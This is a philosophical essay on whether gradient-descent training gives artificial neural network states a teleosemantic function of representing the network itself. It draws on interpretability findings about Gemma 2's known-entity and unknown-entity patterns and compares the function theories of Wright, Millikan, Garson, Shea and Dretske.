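# Whether gradient-descent training can give a network's states the function of representing the network itself

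## Functions from history, and why they matter for network states

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind according to which what a state represents depends on functions, either its own or those of the systems that produce or use it. Most defenders of these theories hold that an item has its function because of what items like it did in the past. Artificial neural networks have a history too, since a training procedure adjusted them step by step according to how well they performed. So we can ask about a network what philosophers ask about a brain: whether its history gave some inner state the function of carrying information, and about what. The question is hardest for states that carry information about the network itself.

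### A state that tracks the network's own recall

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a candidate in Gemma 2, a family of language models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and excluded the rest. They then examined the network's internal activity at the last token (word or piece of a word) of each name. To do this they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate tool that breaks the activity down into a large set of component patterns, only a few of which are active at once. One pattern was active almost only on known names, and another almost only on unknown ones. For example, "Michael Jordan" activates the first, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activates the second.

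Each pattern is a direction spread across many units of the network, but one can still measure how active it is. When the "unknown" pattern is highly active, one can predict that the network's fact-retrieval machinery is about to retrieve nothing. The pattern therefore carries self-information, which here means information that a network state carries about other states of the same network.

The pattern also affects whether the model answers. When Ferrando and colleagues raised the "unknown" pattern in the chat version of the smaller Gemma model, it refused to answer nearly all of their questions about unknown names, and it also refused a question about a famous player. Raising the "known" pattern on a question about a fictional player, Wilson Brown, caused the model to make up an answer. When they altered the weights so that no component could write the "unknown" pattern, refusals dropped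 sharply.

Not every readable state has that much influence. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) studies entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. The paper averages a model's hidden states at one layer over cases of similar entropy and describes these averages as an internal representation of the model's own entropy. But pushing the network's activity towards any of them changed the entropy of its output only marginally. Although an observer can read the entropy from the hidden state, the network seems to make little use of this information, at least for setting the entropy itself.

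Suppose Gemma's "unknown" pattern becomes active on a name whose facts the model can retrieve. We could say that the pattern is wrong in this case, or that it correlates with failed recall slightly less closely than it seemed to. Only the first description treats the pattern as a representation, and the measurements so far do not show which description is correct.

The usual definition of information does not decide it either. Rubner (2022), in *Normal-proper functions in the philosophy of mind*, gives the current orthodoxy: a state A carries information about a state B if and only if

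P(B | A) ≠ P(B),

that is, if the presence of A raises or lowers the chance of B. Say, with invented numbers, that half the names in a test are unknown, and that 95 per cent of the names that set off the pattern are unknown. The pattern lifts the probability from 0.5 to 0.95, so it carries information. The remaining 5 per cent are not mistakes by this definition. They are part of what makes the figure 0.95 and not 1.

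Two further features of the definition make it a poor test for representation. First, it is symmetric. Whenever A changes the probability of B, B changes the probability of A, so failed recall carries information about the dial as well as the reverse. Second, the definition is very easy to satisfy inside a network, because each layer computes its activity from the layers before it and nearly everything correlates with something else. If carrying information about itself were enough for a network to represent itself, any sizeable network would do so many times over.

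### Weights, activations, loss and gradient

Unlike a bare correlation, a network has a definite history. Its weights are the numbers it stores, roughly two billion of them in the smaller Gemma model. They determine how strongly each unit affects the next, and only training changes them. Its activations are the temporary numbers it computes while processing a particular input, and they change with every word. The "unknown" dial is a pattern in the activations, and the weights determine when it appears.

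Training changes the weights so as to reduce a number called the loss. During pre-training, when a language model learns to predict text, the loss for one token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. A probability of 0.1 yields a loss of about 2.3; a probability of 0.5 yields about 0.69. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. A gradient step then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

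new w = w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is the gradient's entry for the weight w, and η is a small number that sets the step size. If the entry is 0.4 and η is 0.01, the weight falls by 0.004, and this change lowers the loss by about 0.0016. The procedure repeats this step over many batches of text.

One detail of the arithmetic matters for everything that follows. Take a weight w that helps to produce an activation a, and affects the output only through a. By the chain rule of calculus,

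∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂a · ∂a/∂w.

The factor ∂L/∂a measures how much the loss would change if the activation were slightly different. If no later part of the network uses the activation, that factor is zero and the gradient does not change the weight. So how training changes a state depends on how the state is used by its consumer, the downstream part of the network that uses it to produce further states or outputs.

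The same procedure continues in post-training, which uses further data on instructions, preferences or rewards to prepare a model for users. Ferrando and colleagues note that Gemma 2's developers included examples that encourage the model to decline rather than make things up. So a chat model has a history in which declining on the right occasions lowered the loss.

### Functions that come from history

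On the etiological theory of function, what a state is for depends on its history. An item's function is an effect of items of its type that explains, through a history of selection or learning, why the item is there. The philosopher Justin Garson, in *Functions and Populations*, uses the example of zebra stripes. According to the leading hypothesis, stripes deter biting flies, because tsetse flies are averse to landing on striped surfaces. Biologists who say that the function of the stripes is to deter flies mean to explain why zebras have stripes. Since an effect cannot bring about its own cause, the etiological explanation refers to the stripes of earlier zebras. Those stripes kept flies away, so striped zebras left more offspring than stripeless ones, and this is part of why there are striped zebras now.

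Philosophers want such a theory to do three things, and the zebra illustrates all three. The first is to provide the explanation just given. The second is to distinguish functions from accidental uses. Stripes also let field biologists tell individual zebras apart, but that isn't their function, because it played no part in keeping stripes around. Similarly, in Rubner's example, a corkscrew that happens to hold a door open functions as a doorstop for the afternoon, but holding doors is still not its function. The third is to allow for malfunction. A zebra's stripes might be too faint to deter any fly, but deterring flies would still be their function. Garson accounts for this by saying that a trait's history determines its function, while its current make-up determines whether it can perform that function.

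Philosophers often call functions of this kind "normative", though most of them mean less by it than the word suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) uses it to mean only that an item can have a function and fail to perform it. This implies nothing about what anyone ought to do.

The chief alternative, the systemic or causal-role theory, identifies a part's function with its contribution to some capacity of the whole system. Researchers who take networks apart usually talk about function this way, and it suits their work. In Ferrando and colleagues' measurements, the "unknown" pattern suppresses the attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that normally fetch facts about a name, which is a causal role. But if a causal role consists of what a part is actually disposed to do, then a part that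 loses the disposition also loses the role, so it can't count as failing to perform it. A complete wiring diagram of Gemma, annotated with what each part does, would not settle which of those effects are functions in the etiological sense.

### From malfunction to misrepresentation

A state can have a function that it fails to perform, and teleosemantics uses this fact to explain how a state can be wrong. The encyclopedia entry starts with what it calls the crude causal theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it. Suppose cats usually cause a certain belief in Joan, but one evening a small fox causes it. She seems to be mistaken, but on the crude theory she isn't, because foxes are now among the causes of the belief, and its content must be something like "a cat or a small fox". Any other apparent error would widen the content in the same way, so the crude theory can't explain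 how a state could be wrong.

The philosopher Fred Dretske first tried to explain content in terms of information alone, then revised that account in the 1980s. A state indicates something only when that thing is the case, so indication can't be false. But a state can have the function of indicating something and fail to perform it. In a version Rubner calls vastly simplified, states of a type represent a property F if and only if their function is to carry information about Fs. If Joan's belief has the function of carrying information about cats, it is false of the fox.

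Damage is one source of error. Rubner imagines a person with an inner state whose function is to carry information about red surfaces. After an injury to the retina, only green things cause the state, so it misrepresents every time it occurs. Errors can also arise in a healthy system. If a red lamp shines on a white wall, the same state, in perfect order, can occur in someone who takes the wall to be red. Rubner does not count this as a malfunction, since the state can still do its job. Other writers use the word more loosely, for any failure to perform a function on an occasion, so the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry distinguish merely malfunctioning from being unable to function. Under either usage, a state is wrong when it occurs without the condition it has the function of carrying information about.

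On this view, whether the stray activation in Gemma is an error depends on the function of the "unknown" pattern. If the pattern has the function of informing about failed recall, then its activity on a name the model can recall is an error, whether the cause is corrupted weights or an odd spelling. If it has no such function, the activation is only another data point in a correlation. The pattern might instead have the function of informing about how rare a name is, since the names a model cannot recall are mostly those that were rare in its training text. Rarity is a fact about the text, not the network, so the pattern would then represent something, and could misrepresent it, without being a self-representation, which is a state with content about its own system.

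### Why theories of consciousness raise the question

Interest in self-representation comes largely from theories that treat it as the distinguishing feature of conscious states. According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when its subject has a separate state that represents it in a suitable way. Kriegel (2007), in *The Same-Order Monitoring Theory of Consciousness*, argues for a variant in which the two states are not separate. In the simplest version, a state is conscious if and only if it suitably represents itself. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discussion of Kriegel's later book, *Subjective Consciousness*, gives the example of seeing a ripe tomato. The experience has one layer of content about the tomato and another about the experience itself.

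Both kinds of theory rest on a short argument that Kriegel takes from William Lycan. If a person is wholly unaware of a state, that state is unconscious, so a conscious state is one the person is aware of. Being aware of something involves representing it. A conscious state is therefore one that its subject represents. Critics reject the first or second step. Dretske, for example, denied that a person must be aware of a state for it to be conscious. Anyone who accepts the argument and wants to apply it to machines needs to know which machine states represent other states of the same machine.

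Some theories of consciousness do not depend on functions from history. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) presents recurrent processing theory as holding that the right kind of local feedback loop is necessary and sufficient for experience. An engineer could check for such loops by inspecting the architecture. A self-representational theory requires more than a loop. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, the resulting howl depends on the amplifier's settings and carries information about them, but nobody supposes that the howl could misrepresent the amplifier. Language models also have a loop, since each token they produce becomes part of their next input.

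*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) finds that three otherwise different theories explicitly require self-related representation: higher-order theories, attention schema theory (on which the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention) and self-model theory. In the paper's own experiments on an artificial agent, a decoder could read a piece of self-related information from the agent's internal states, even under kinds of corruption absent from training. The paper still does not conclude that the agent has a representation separable from its ordinary encoding of tokens, and bases its case on behaviour instead.

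Kriegel also notes that naturalistic accounts of representation tend to require a causal link between a representation and what it represents, and no state causes itself. This is one reason he prefers a version of self-representation in which one part of a conscious state represents another part. Teleosemantics is an obvious theory to try here, since it sets a test that feedback and readability alone do not meet.

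### The argument

Applied to trained networks, the test yields an argument with three premises.

1. A state represents its own system only if it has the function of informing about that system, and such functions come only from certain kinds of history.
2. Training by gradient descent is a history of one of those kinds.
3. Gradient descent sometimes shapes a state because the state informs about the network.

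Conclusion: some states of trained networks have the function of informing about the network, and so meet a necessary condition for representing it.

The conclusion is weaker than "some networks represent themselves", because the opening premise gives only a necessary condition. Rubner's one-line theory would support the stronger claim by making the function sufficient as well, but few teleosemanticists would accept so simple a theory. Opponents of the premise hold that an item could have functions without any history of selection.

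The premise about gradient descent is open to doubt because philosophers disagree about which histories confer etiological functions. A thing has such a function only if its history includes effects that explain why it is present. Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, extends functions to synapses that outlast their rivals, but he distinguishes such selection from construction, the directed building or altering of a structure without choosing among existing variants. A gradient step computes a direction and alters the network's only set of weights, which on its face looks more like construction. A defender can't settle the matter by citing the engineers' wish that the model decline when it lacked the facts, because the training process has to confer the function by itself. According to the encyclopedia entry, a theory meant to account for representation at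 its most basic cannot derive functions from people's intentions, since intentions are already representations.

Gemma offers suggestive evidence that training shapes states because they carry information about the network. Ferrando and colleagues used autoencoders from an existing suite, Gemma Scope, that had been trained on the base model, the version without chat tuning. The patterns they found with these autoencoders also controlled refusals in the chat model, so they infer that chat tuning repurposed a mechanism built during pre-training. If so, the patterns may at first have carried incidental self-information, which was present but did not help explain how training shaped the network. Chat tuning may then have turned it into trained-for self-information, which does help explain this. Steering the finished model cannot establish that this happened. It shows that refusals depend on the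 patterns, but they would also depend on them if tuning had tied refusals to the patterns because they track rare names.

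## Which kinds of history confer a function

The argument's first premise is that only certain kinds of history confer the functions that matter for representation. Natural selection over many generations is the agreed example, but a theory that recognised only natural selection would leave out much of what brains do. Garson illustrates this with the visual word form area, a patch of cortex that, in readers of English, responds to words that follow English spelling. Writing is too recent for natural selection to have shaped the patch for reading, and literacy doesn't seem to increase fitness. Neuroscientists still tend to believe that the patch has the function of helping people recognise written words. If they are right, some processes within a single lifetime confer functions, and a theory has to specify which ones.

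### Wright's formula and the leaking hose

Larry Wright, the first philosopher to defend a developed etiological theory, set a very loose condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his analysis of 1976, on which the function of X is Z if and only if

1. Z is a consequence of X's being there, and
2. X is there because it does Z.

On Wright's formula, pumping blood is a function of hearts because it is a consequence of there being hearts, and hearts are there because they pump blood. Wright intended the formula for tools as well as organs, and it does not mention selection. The first clause makes malfunction hard to explain, since pumping is not a consequence of a heart that cannot pump. Later etiological theorists tend to drop that clause, but the second, that hearts are there because they pump blood, caused more trouble.

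In *Wright on functions* (1976), the philosopher Christopher Boorse attacked the theory with counterexamples. In one that Garson retells, a hose in a laboratory leaks poisonous gas. Every scientist who tries to mend it passes out, so the leak persists. Knocking out scientists is a consequence of the leak and the reason it is still there, so by Wright's formula it is the leak's function. Many other things persist because of their own effects. A stick pinned against a rock in a stream may stay there because of the backwash it creates. Panic attacks make people watch their bodily sensations closely, which brings on more panic attacks.

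Wright later accepted a counterexample of this kind, in which a man grips a live pole and the current stops him from letting go. His amended theory of 2010 requires the consequence to be a "virtue", which for functions from natural selection means an adaptive effect. That rules out the electrocuted man, but it leaves open what counts as a virtue when a function comes from learning. An animal can learn habits that harm it. Garson suggests that drug addiction may involve brain structures that are functional by the standard of selection within the brain but dysfunctional by that of natural selection.

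How much the leak should count against Wright depends on what a theory of function is for. Ruth Millikan observes that many writers on function assume they are analysing a concept, and she uses Wright and Boorse as examples. The leak is a serious problem for conceptual analysis, because nobody would ordinarily say that it has a function. A teleosemanticist may give ordinary usage less weight, but would still have reason to exclude the leak. If something had a function whenever its own effects kept it going, the howl of a microphone next to its loudspeaker would have one too, and we could no longer use functions to distinguish representations from feedback loops.

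### Four tighter conditions

In the early 1980s Millikan and Karen Neander independently proposed that an item's function is what selection favoured it for doing. In 1991 Neander offered a definition for physiology, on which an organ's function is whatever organs of its type did that contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors and caused natural selection to favour the underlying genotype. This definition excludes the leak, but it would also exclude any function the word form area acquired through learning to read.

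Millikan's condition is wider, since she requires copying but not genes. In her theory, an item has the direct proper function F if it arose from earlier items by reproduction or something like copying, and if it is there because those earlier items did F. A handshake qualifies because people repeat the gesture because of what earlier handshakes achieved. The leak has no such function, since it is a single leak that lasts without being copied.

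She also recognises derived proper functions. An item has the derived function F if the mechanism that produced it has the function F and normally performs F by producing items of this sort. Suppose a chameleon in a strange setting takes on a colour pattern that no chameleon has ever had. The pattern has no ancestors, so it has no direct function. But the chameleon's pigment mechanism has the function of camouflage and performs it by producing patterns, so the new pattern has the derived function of camouflage as soon as it appears, before it has hidden the animal from any predator.

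Garson accepts derived functions but thinks they poorly explain what a newly formed part of the brain is for. The mechanism that produced the word form area might be for recognising shapes, for communication, or for tracking correlations of any kind. Each possibility gives the area a different derived function, and it isn't obvious how a researcher would choose between them.

His own generalized selected effects theory drops the requirement of copying. On this theory, a trait's function is the activity that in the past contributed to its differential reproduction or differential retention within a biological population. Differential retention means some members of a population last longer than others because of what they do, without being copied. The leak lasts, but its gas doesn't make it outlast other leaks in a population, so it has no function.

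To confer a function, reinforcement must be differential, meaning that a synapse (a connection between nerve cells) must be reinforced over some other synapse because of what it does. David Papineau and Peter Godfrey-Smith had already suggested that brain mechanisms could acquire functions when learning reinforced or maintained them because of their effects. Garson replies that frequent use typically changes a synapse in ways that make further use more likely. If reinforcement alone were enough, almost every synapse whose formation depends on activity would therefore have a function, for the same reason that Boorse's leak would.

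Nicholas Shea's account has no such requirement of rivals. Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, quotes his definition, on which an output F of a system S is a stabilised function if and only if something has systematically stabilised the production of F in one of three ways:

- F contributed directly to the evolutionary success of systems that produce it.
- F contributed, through learning, to S's disposition to produce it.
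- S is an organism, and F contributed directly to its persistence.

For example, a bacterium that swims away from poison survives to do so again, and this gives the behaviour a function under the last clause. Shea's learning clause is about learning from feedback, and he counts near misses as well as successes. Someone rewarded for touching a screen close to a target may get better at hitting the target, and hitting it can then be a function of the reaching.

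The leaking hose is not an organism, does not learn, and has no lineage, so it fails every clause. Shea excludes it by listing the acceptable histories rather than giving a single principle that covers them all. He prefers a list because he expects any single condition to let in too much, and because the listed kinds of history tend to go with robustness. An output is robust if the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and across a range of external conditions. Shea calls a robust output a task function if it has been stabilised or if a designer intended it. Correlation comes in later, when he explains representation. An inner state represents something if it stands in a usable relation to that thing, such as correlation, and if the way the system processes the state is crucial to performing the task.

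Dretske builds correlation into the history itself. In his theory learning recruits an indicator, a state that already carries information about some condition, and gives it control over behaviour. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out what this requires:

1. Internal states of type R correlate with a condition E in the environment.
2. The system learns to produce outputs of type B when it is in an R-state.
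3. It learns this partly because R-states correlate with E.

Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird already has a visual state that occurs when red pellets are in view. It pecks at some pellets while exploring, finds them palatable, and learns to peck when the state occurs. Pecking in response to the state would have been rewarded less reliably if the state had not correlated with the pellets, so the correlation helps explain why the state now controls pecking. On Dretske's view, the state thereby comes to represent red pellets. The hose does not meet this condition because it does not learn.

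The reason for requiring a history of learning is less clear. Daniel Dennett objected that evolution or design could connect a state to a behaviour just as well. Butlin points out that without the restriction, thermostats and plants would count as agents, and agency was Dretske's concern in that part of his work. Dretske also had a reason that concerned content. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them down towards oxygen-free mud, and a bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their death. Whether this is a natural case of error depends on what the magnets have the function of indicating. They indicated oxygen-free mud by indicating magnetic north, so their history supports either as the thing they have the function of indicating, and the bar magnet does not mislead the bacteria about magnetic north.

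Dretske answered in 1986 that a creature represents a distant condition only if it can keep learning new ways to detect that condition. If it can, no fixed list of nearby signs fits its history as well as the distant condition does. Barry Loewer replied that learning stops at death, so every creature's list is finite. By 1988 Dretske no longer required learning for a state to have content, though he still required it for content that explains behaviour.

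Dretske's strict definition of indication creates a further difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. A state R indicates a condition E only if the probability of E given R is one, at least while certain background conditions hold. R could therefore never occur without E during recruitment, and few creatures learn from signs that reliable. Butlin's wording avoids the problem by requiring only correlation. Millikan's more basic objection is that no system can have the function of producing states that carry correlational information. A correlation holds across many cases, and her visual system cannot have the function of ensuring that other people's visual systems signal red only in response to red things. A defender of Dretske can answer that the state need not be responsible for the correlation, which only has to hold in the learner's own past and help explain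 what the learner came to do. The history Dretske describes would then remain possible, but Millikan could still deny that it gives the state the function of informing rather than some other function.

### Trial and error, antibodies and synapses

The accounts differ on histories that all seem to involve keeping what works. For example, a rat presses a lever by chance, gets food, and comes to press it more often. Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the free energy principle*, apply Millikan's theory by treating earlier presses as the "ancestors" of later ones. The disposition to press proliferates in the sense that it becomes more likely to occur than other possible dispositions. This stretches the idea of copying, since no press serves as a template for the next. Garson's theory requires only that pressing prevailed over the rat's other behaviours, and Shea's clause about learning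 directly covers the case.

Dretske's conditions are harder to satisfy than those of the other three accounts, for which the reward alone was enough. If the rat simply presses more often whatever is going on around it, learning has changed its behaviour without giving any indicator control over it. But suppose the lever yields food only when a lamp is lit. A visual state that correlates with the lamp can then come to control the pressing because of that correlation, which satisfies Dretske's conditions.

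Antibody selection involves copying in the ordinary sense. The body produces immune cells with receptors of many shapes. When a receptor binds to an invader, the cell multiplies, and its descendants release antibodies that bind to the same invader. Garson says this would easily fit Millikan's model, although Millikan does not discuss it, because some antibodies replicate more than others. It fits his own theory for the same reason. On Shea's theory, the function depends on what counts as the system. If a line of immune cells can count, binding the invader contributes to that line's success, but if only the whole organism can, the function is to fight off the infection, which helps the organism persist.

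This case nearly meets Dretske's conditions. Binding correlates with the presence of the invader, and this correlation helps to explain why cells with that receptor are now common. But each cell would have multiplied on binding from the start. Selection changed the number of such cells without connecting an internal state to a new output. Conditioning, Dretske's own model of recruitment, does make such a connection.

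The disagreement between Millikan and Garson matters most for synapses. Garson describes a selectionist picture in which a brain region first grows more connections than it needs, largely at random, and activity then determines which survive. He takes one standard example from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who in the 1960s deprived newborn kittens of sight in one eye for the first months of life and recorded from single cells in the visual cortex. About 80 per cent of these cells respond to either eye in normal cats, but in the deprived kittens nearly all responded only to the eye that had stayed open. The usual explanation is that synapses carrying signals from the two eyes compete, and the inactive ones lose.

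On Millikan's theory, the surviving synapses have no direct function, since they survived without reproducing. At most they have a derived one, from whatever mechanism produced them. On Garson's theory they have a direct function, since they outlasted competing synapses because of the signals they carried. Nothing rewarded the kitten for what it did, so neither Shea's clause about learning from feedback nor Dretske's conditions apply. On these two accounts, any function would have to come from elsewhere, such as the evolutionary history of the visual system.

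A different history of synapses would satisfy both accounts. In 1964 the physiologist J. Z. Young proposed that in octopuses and their relatives, different synapses at first produce different behaviours at random. A successful behaviour sends back a signal that strengthens the synapse responsible for it and weakens or eliminates those that control contrary behaviours. On Shea's account, the successful behaviour then has a stabilised function. If the strengthened synapse also links a visual state to a movement, and success depended on what that state correlated with, then the animal recruits an indicator by strengthening the synapse.

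### Whether copying matters

Garson argues from parity for dropping the copying requirement. Philosophers who accept functions in trial-and-error learning and antibody selection do so because what an item did explains why it is there instead of some alternative. This is as true of a surviving synapse as of an antibody. Garson says that the selection of synapses is "in every other respect analogous" to the accepted cases, so anyone who denies that synapses have direct functions has to explain why copying should make the difference. He adds that his theory is simpler because it explains functions in several domains by a single process, while Millikan's requires both selection and production by something selected.

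One possible reason concerns malfunction. A heart that was malformed from birth has never pumped blood, but it has the function of pumping because the hearts it descends from did. Copying lets an item inherit a function from ancestors that performed it. An item that selection retains without copying has no such ancestors, so it must have done the job itself before it can have the function. A synapse that was retained because it worked can malfunction if it later degenerates, but one that never worked cannot, unless it has a derived function. Functions from retention therefore allow for less error than functions from descent, though this does not refute the argument from parity.

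Garson spends more effort on the objection that his theory gives functions to too many things. Justine Kingsbury imagines a beach of large rocks that vary in hardness. The harder rocks resist erosion and outlast the softer ones, which looks like differential retention, but no one thinks resisting erosion is their function. William Wimsatt had a similar worry in 1972 about stars, some of which last longer than others.

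Part of the reply is that the theory concerns only biological functions, but Garson considers the definition of a population more important. Following Roberta Millstein, he holds that individuals belong to the same population because they interact in ways that affect their fitness, which for synapses means their propensity to persist. These interactions can be competitive or cooperative, but being close together isn't enough. Each rock on the beach erodes at its own rate whatever happens to the others, so the rocks are not a population and none of them has a function.

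Garson acknowledges that this definition excludes a case biologists would normally call natural selection. Richard Lewontin described two strains of bacteria in a test tube with unlimited resources, one of which divides faster and so makes up a growing share of the total. If the strains do not affect each other, they are two populations by Garson's definition, so there can be no selection between them. He offers the definition as a working characterisation and does not claim that it states necessary and sufficient conditions.

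The definition also fails to exclude rocks on a slightly different beach, where they lie so close together that each hard rock breaks the waves for the softer ones behind it. There, one rock's persistence affects that of others, and the hard rocks still last longest because they resist erosion. Only the restriction to biology excludes these rocks, and it needs some justification beyond the wish to exclude them. Requiring competition would help, since sheltering a neighbour is not competing with it. But Garson says that competition is not strictly necessary even for the selection of synapses, so a theory that required it would be narrower than his.

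Shea's account excludes both beach cases because rocks do not learn, evolve or live. Some cases involving people are harder. If each panic attack makes a person more prone to the next, one might describe this as learning, and producing panic could then count as a stabilised function of the person's behaviour. To avoid this result, Shea has to distinguish feedback-based learning from a disposition that merely strengthens itself. He takes the category of feedback-based learning from the behavioural sciences and does not define it further.

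The accounts therefore demand different things of a history before it confers a function:

| Account | Copying | A population | Feedback | A role for correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan, direct functions | Yes, in a broad sense | A family of copies | No | No |
| Millikan, derived functions | Not of the item, but its producer needs a function already | No | No | No |
| Garson | No, retention is enough | Yes, with members that affect one another's fitness | No | No |
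| Shea | No | Only where the function comes from evolution | Only where the function comes from learning | Not for the function, but it can help to fix content |
| Dretske | No | No | Yes, through learning | Yes, it must help to explain what the system learned |

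## Whether gradient descent is a selection process

Several philosophers compare training with natural selection to defend the argument's second premise, that gradient descent is a kind of history that confers functions. Both turn something that performs badly into something that performs well through many small changes. How strongly the comparison supports the premise depends on how each change comes about.

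### One update and one generation

Take a toy network with one activation, a, and one weight, v. The activation is 1 when a name is unfamiliar and 0 otherwise, and the network declines to answer with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−va)).

Suppose the training data pair an unfamiliar name with a refusal, and v starts at 0. One update then goes as follows:

1. The network processes the name and declines with probability 0.5.
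2. The training program computes the loss, −ln 0.5, which is about 0.693.
3. The program works backwards through the arithmetic to find the gradient, ∂L/∂v = −(1 − p)a = −0.5.
4. It applies the rule new v = v − η · ∂L/∂v. With a step size of 0.1, v rises from 0 to 0.05.

The network now declines with a probability of about 0.512, and its loss on the same name is about 0.668.

An evolutionary procedure could reach the same result. It starts with a thousand copies of the network, each with a slightly different v chosen at random around 0. When the copies process the name, those with a higher v have a lower loss, so the procedure gives them more offspring, each with its parent's v plus a small random change. After one generation, the average v has risen.

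In the second procedure, the networks vary, the procedure compares their losses, and those with lower loss leave more copies. Gradient descent works on a single network, whose weight has one value at a time. The text varies from batch to batch, but it is part of the network's environment. The gradient compares the current weight with slightly higher and lower values, but those values exist only in the calculation.

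Gradient descent also keeps each new weight without first testing it. If the loss is w², w is 1 and the step size is 1.1, the update changes w to −1.2 and keeps it there, even though the loss rises from 1 to 1.44. Evolution produces bad variants too, but they tend to leave fewer descendants. So the case against the premise that gradient descent is a selection process is that training has no population, and that it computes its changes instead of trying variants and keeping the successful ones.

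### Selection against construction

This difference matters a great deal on Garson's theory, because he holds that selection produces new functions in the brain, while construction at best amplifies existing ones. In his example of construction, neuron A connects to neuron B, and whenever A makes B fire, B may grow new branches and A new endings. The connection gets stronger without having to outcompete another. He reads Donald Hebb's 1949 law as a classic statement of construction. According to the law, when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, the two change so that the first becomes more likely to fire the second.

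A common way to write Hebb's law is

change in v = η · a · b,

where a and b are the activity of the two cells. For a connection in an artificial network, the chain rule gives a similar formula:

change in v = −η · a · δ.

Here δ is the rate at which the loss rises as the input to the receiving unit increases. Under both rules, what happens at the two ends of a connection determines how much it changes, and neither rule requires a surplus of connections to select from.

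Immunologists similarly distinguished instruction from selection. Before biologists accepted that the body selects among antibodies it already makes, some held an "instructionist" theory, on which a flexible antibody takes its shape from the invader. Pre-training looks more like instruction than selection, because the text supplies the correct next word and the training program adjusts the network towards it, whether or not the network had ever ranked that word highly.

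One might reply that selection is just the strengthening of some connections and the weakening of others, which happens in all learning. Francis Crick made this point in 1989 as a criticism of selectionist theories of the brain, complaining that "almost everybody's theory could be called a theory of synaptic selection". If he was right, the second premise would be true, but too many things would have functions. The circuits that produce an epileptic seizure also consist of strengthened connections, so they would have the function of producing seizures.

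Garson answers with his definition of a population. Suppose neuron A connects to neuron C, and B connects to D. A and C often fire together, so their synapse gets stronger, while B and D fire out of step and theirs gets weaker. If neither synapse affects the other, then, like synapses in two different people's brains, they do not form a population, and there has been no selection.

Experiments can distinguish the two cases. Hubel and Wiesel's kittens lost their responses to an eye that had been closed, but kittens raised in the dark keep roughly the normal pattern of responses to both eyes. This suggests that the closed eye's connections are lost only when the other eye's connections are active, because disuse alone should have removed the dark-raised kittens' responses to both eyes. Construction can happen at the same time as this loss, since after one eye has been closed, the nerve fibres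 serving the open eye grow longer and branch more than they do in a normal kitten.

The kittens also show that the population can consist of synapses within one brain rather than whole brains. The objection that training involves only one network is therefore not decisive, because the connections within that network might form a population. Suppose two units feed the same output, which should equal 1. The first has an activation of 1 and the second an activation of 0.5, both weights start at 0, and the loss is half the squared error. Gradient descent takes the first weight to 0.8 and the second to 0.4, at which point the error is zero and both stop changing. Without the first unit, the second weight would have grown to 2. In effect, the two weights compete for a limited resource, the remaining error.

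Whether this is selection depends on whether it affects how long each weight lasts. In the example neither weight disappears, and under plain gradient descent a small weight is as permanent as a large one. Many training procedures also include weight decay, however, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step:

new w = w − η(∂L/∂w + λw),

where λ sets the strength of the decay. A weight of 2 with λ at 0.01 holds steady only if ∂L/∂w is −0.02, that is, only if the loss would rise were the weight any smaller. If the weight stopped helping, it would shrink towards zero. Under weight decay a connection therefore lasts because of what it does, and how much it can do depends on the connections around it.

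Gradient descent also avoids Garson's worry about synapses that strengthen through use alone, because a busy connection does not change if its δ is zero. Training is directed, as construction is, but it responds to whether a connection's effects are good or bad, which in the brain is more typical of selection.

### Three defences of the analogy

Defenders of the premise do not discuss this contrast in detail, so it is unclear whether their arguments establish selection or only stabilisation in Shea's sense.

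Butlin gives the example of AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, some pattern of activity comes to correlate with pictures of pandas. Because of that correlation, training tends to preserve combinations of weights through which the pattern causes the output "panda". In general, he says, training preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifies those that have the wrong ones.

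The update rule supports the second half of this description, about how weights reach their values, better than the first, about why they are preserved. Plain gradient descent leaves a weight alone when its gradient is zero, which happens when the weight is already at its best value but also when it makes no difference to the output. A weight's persistence is therefore not evidence that it has good effects. Its effects do explain how it reached its value. In the toy network, v rose because a higher v would lower the loss. Weight decay makes the claim about preservation true as well, since a weight then needs continuing good effects to persist.

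This is stabilisation, which is all Butlin needs, because he relies on Shea's account rather than Garson's. He also says the analogy with natural selection is imperfect. In his mapping, natural selection acts on populations and learning acts on systems, so a network corresponds to a whole population and its weights correspond to the traits that spread or die out within it. Nothing in the mapping corresponds to one organism leaving more offspring than another.

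Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) defend a bolder version of the analogy in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, arguing that weight configurations that reduce prediction error are more likely to be retained, much as traits that enhance fitness are more likely to persist. They accept one crucial difference, that mutations are random while training adjusts weights in the direction of lower loss. But they think this difference is irrelevant to teleosemantics, because evolution and training are both optimisation processes that create a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

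They are probably right that randomness is not the issue. Even Garson says that the synapses the brain selects among need not have formed at random. The more important difference is that a gradient step produces only one new configuration, with no alternative to retain instead. Optimisation is also not enough to give something a function. A marble sliding through thick syrup down the side of a bowl follows nearly the same equation as a weight in training, with height in place of the loss. It stops at the bottom, but nobody thinks that its resting place has a function. Training differs because the loss depends on what the network does with its inputs, so the weights change in response to its performance. That is a reason to call training learning from feedback, but it does not show that training is a selection process.

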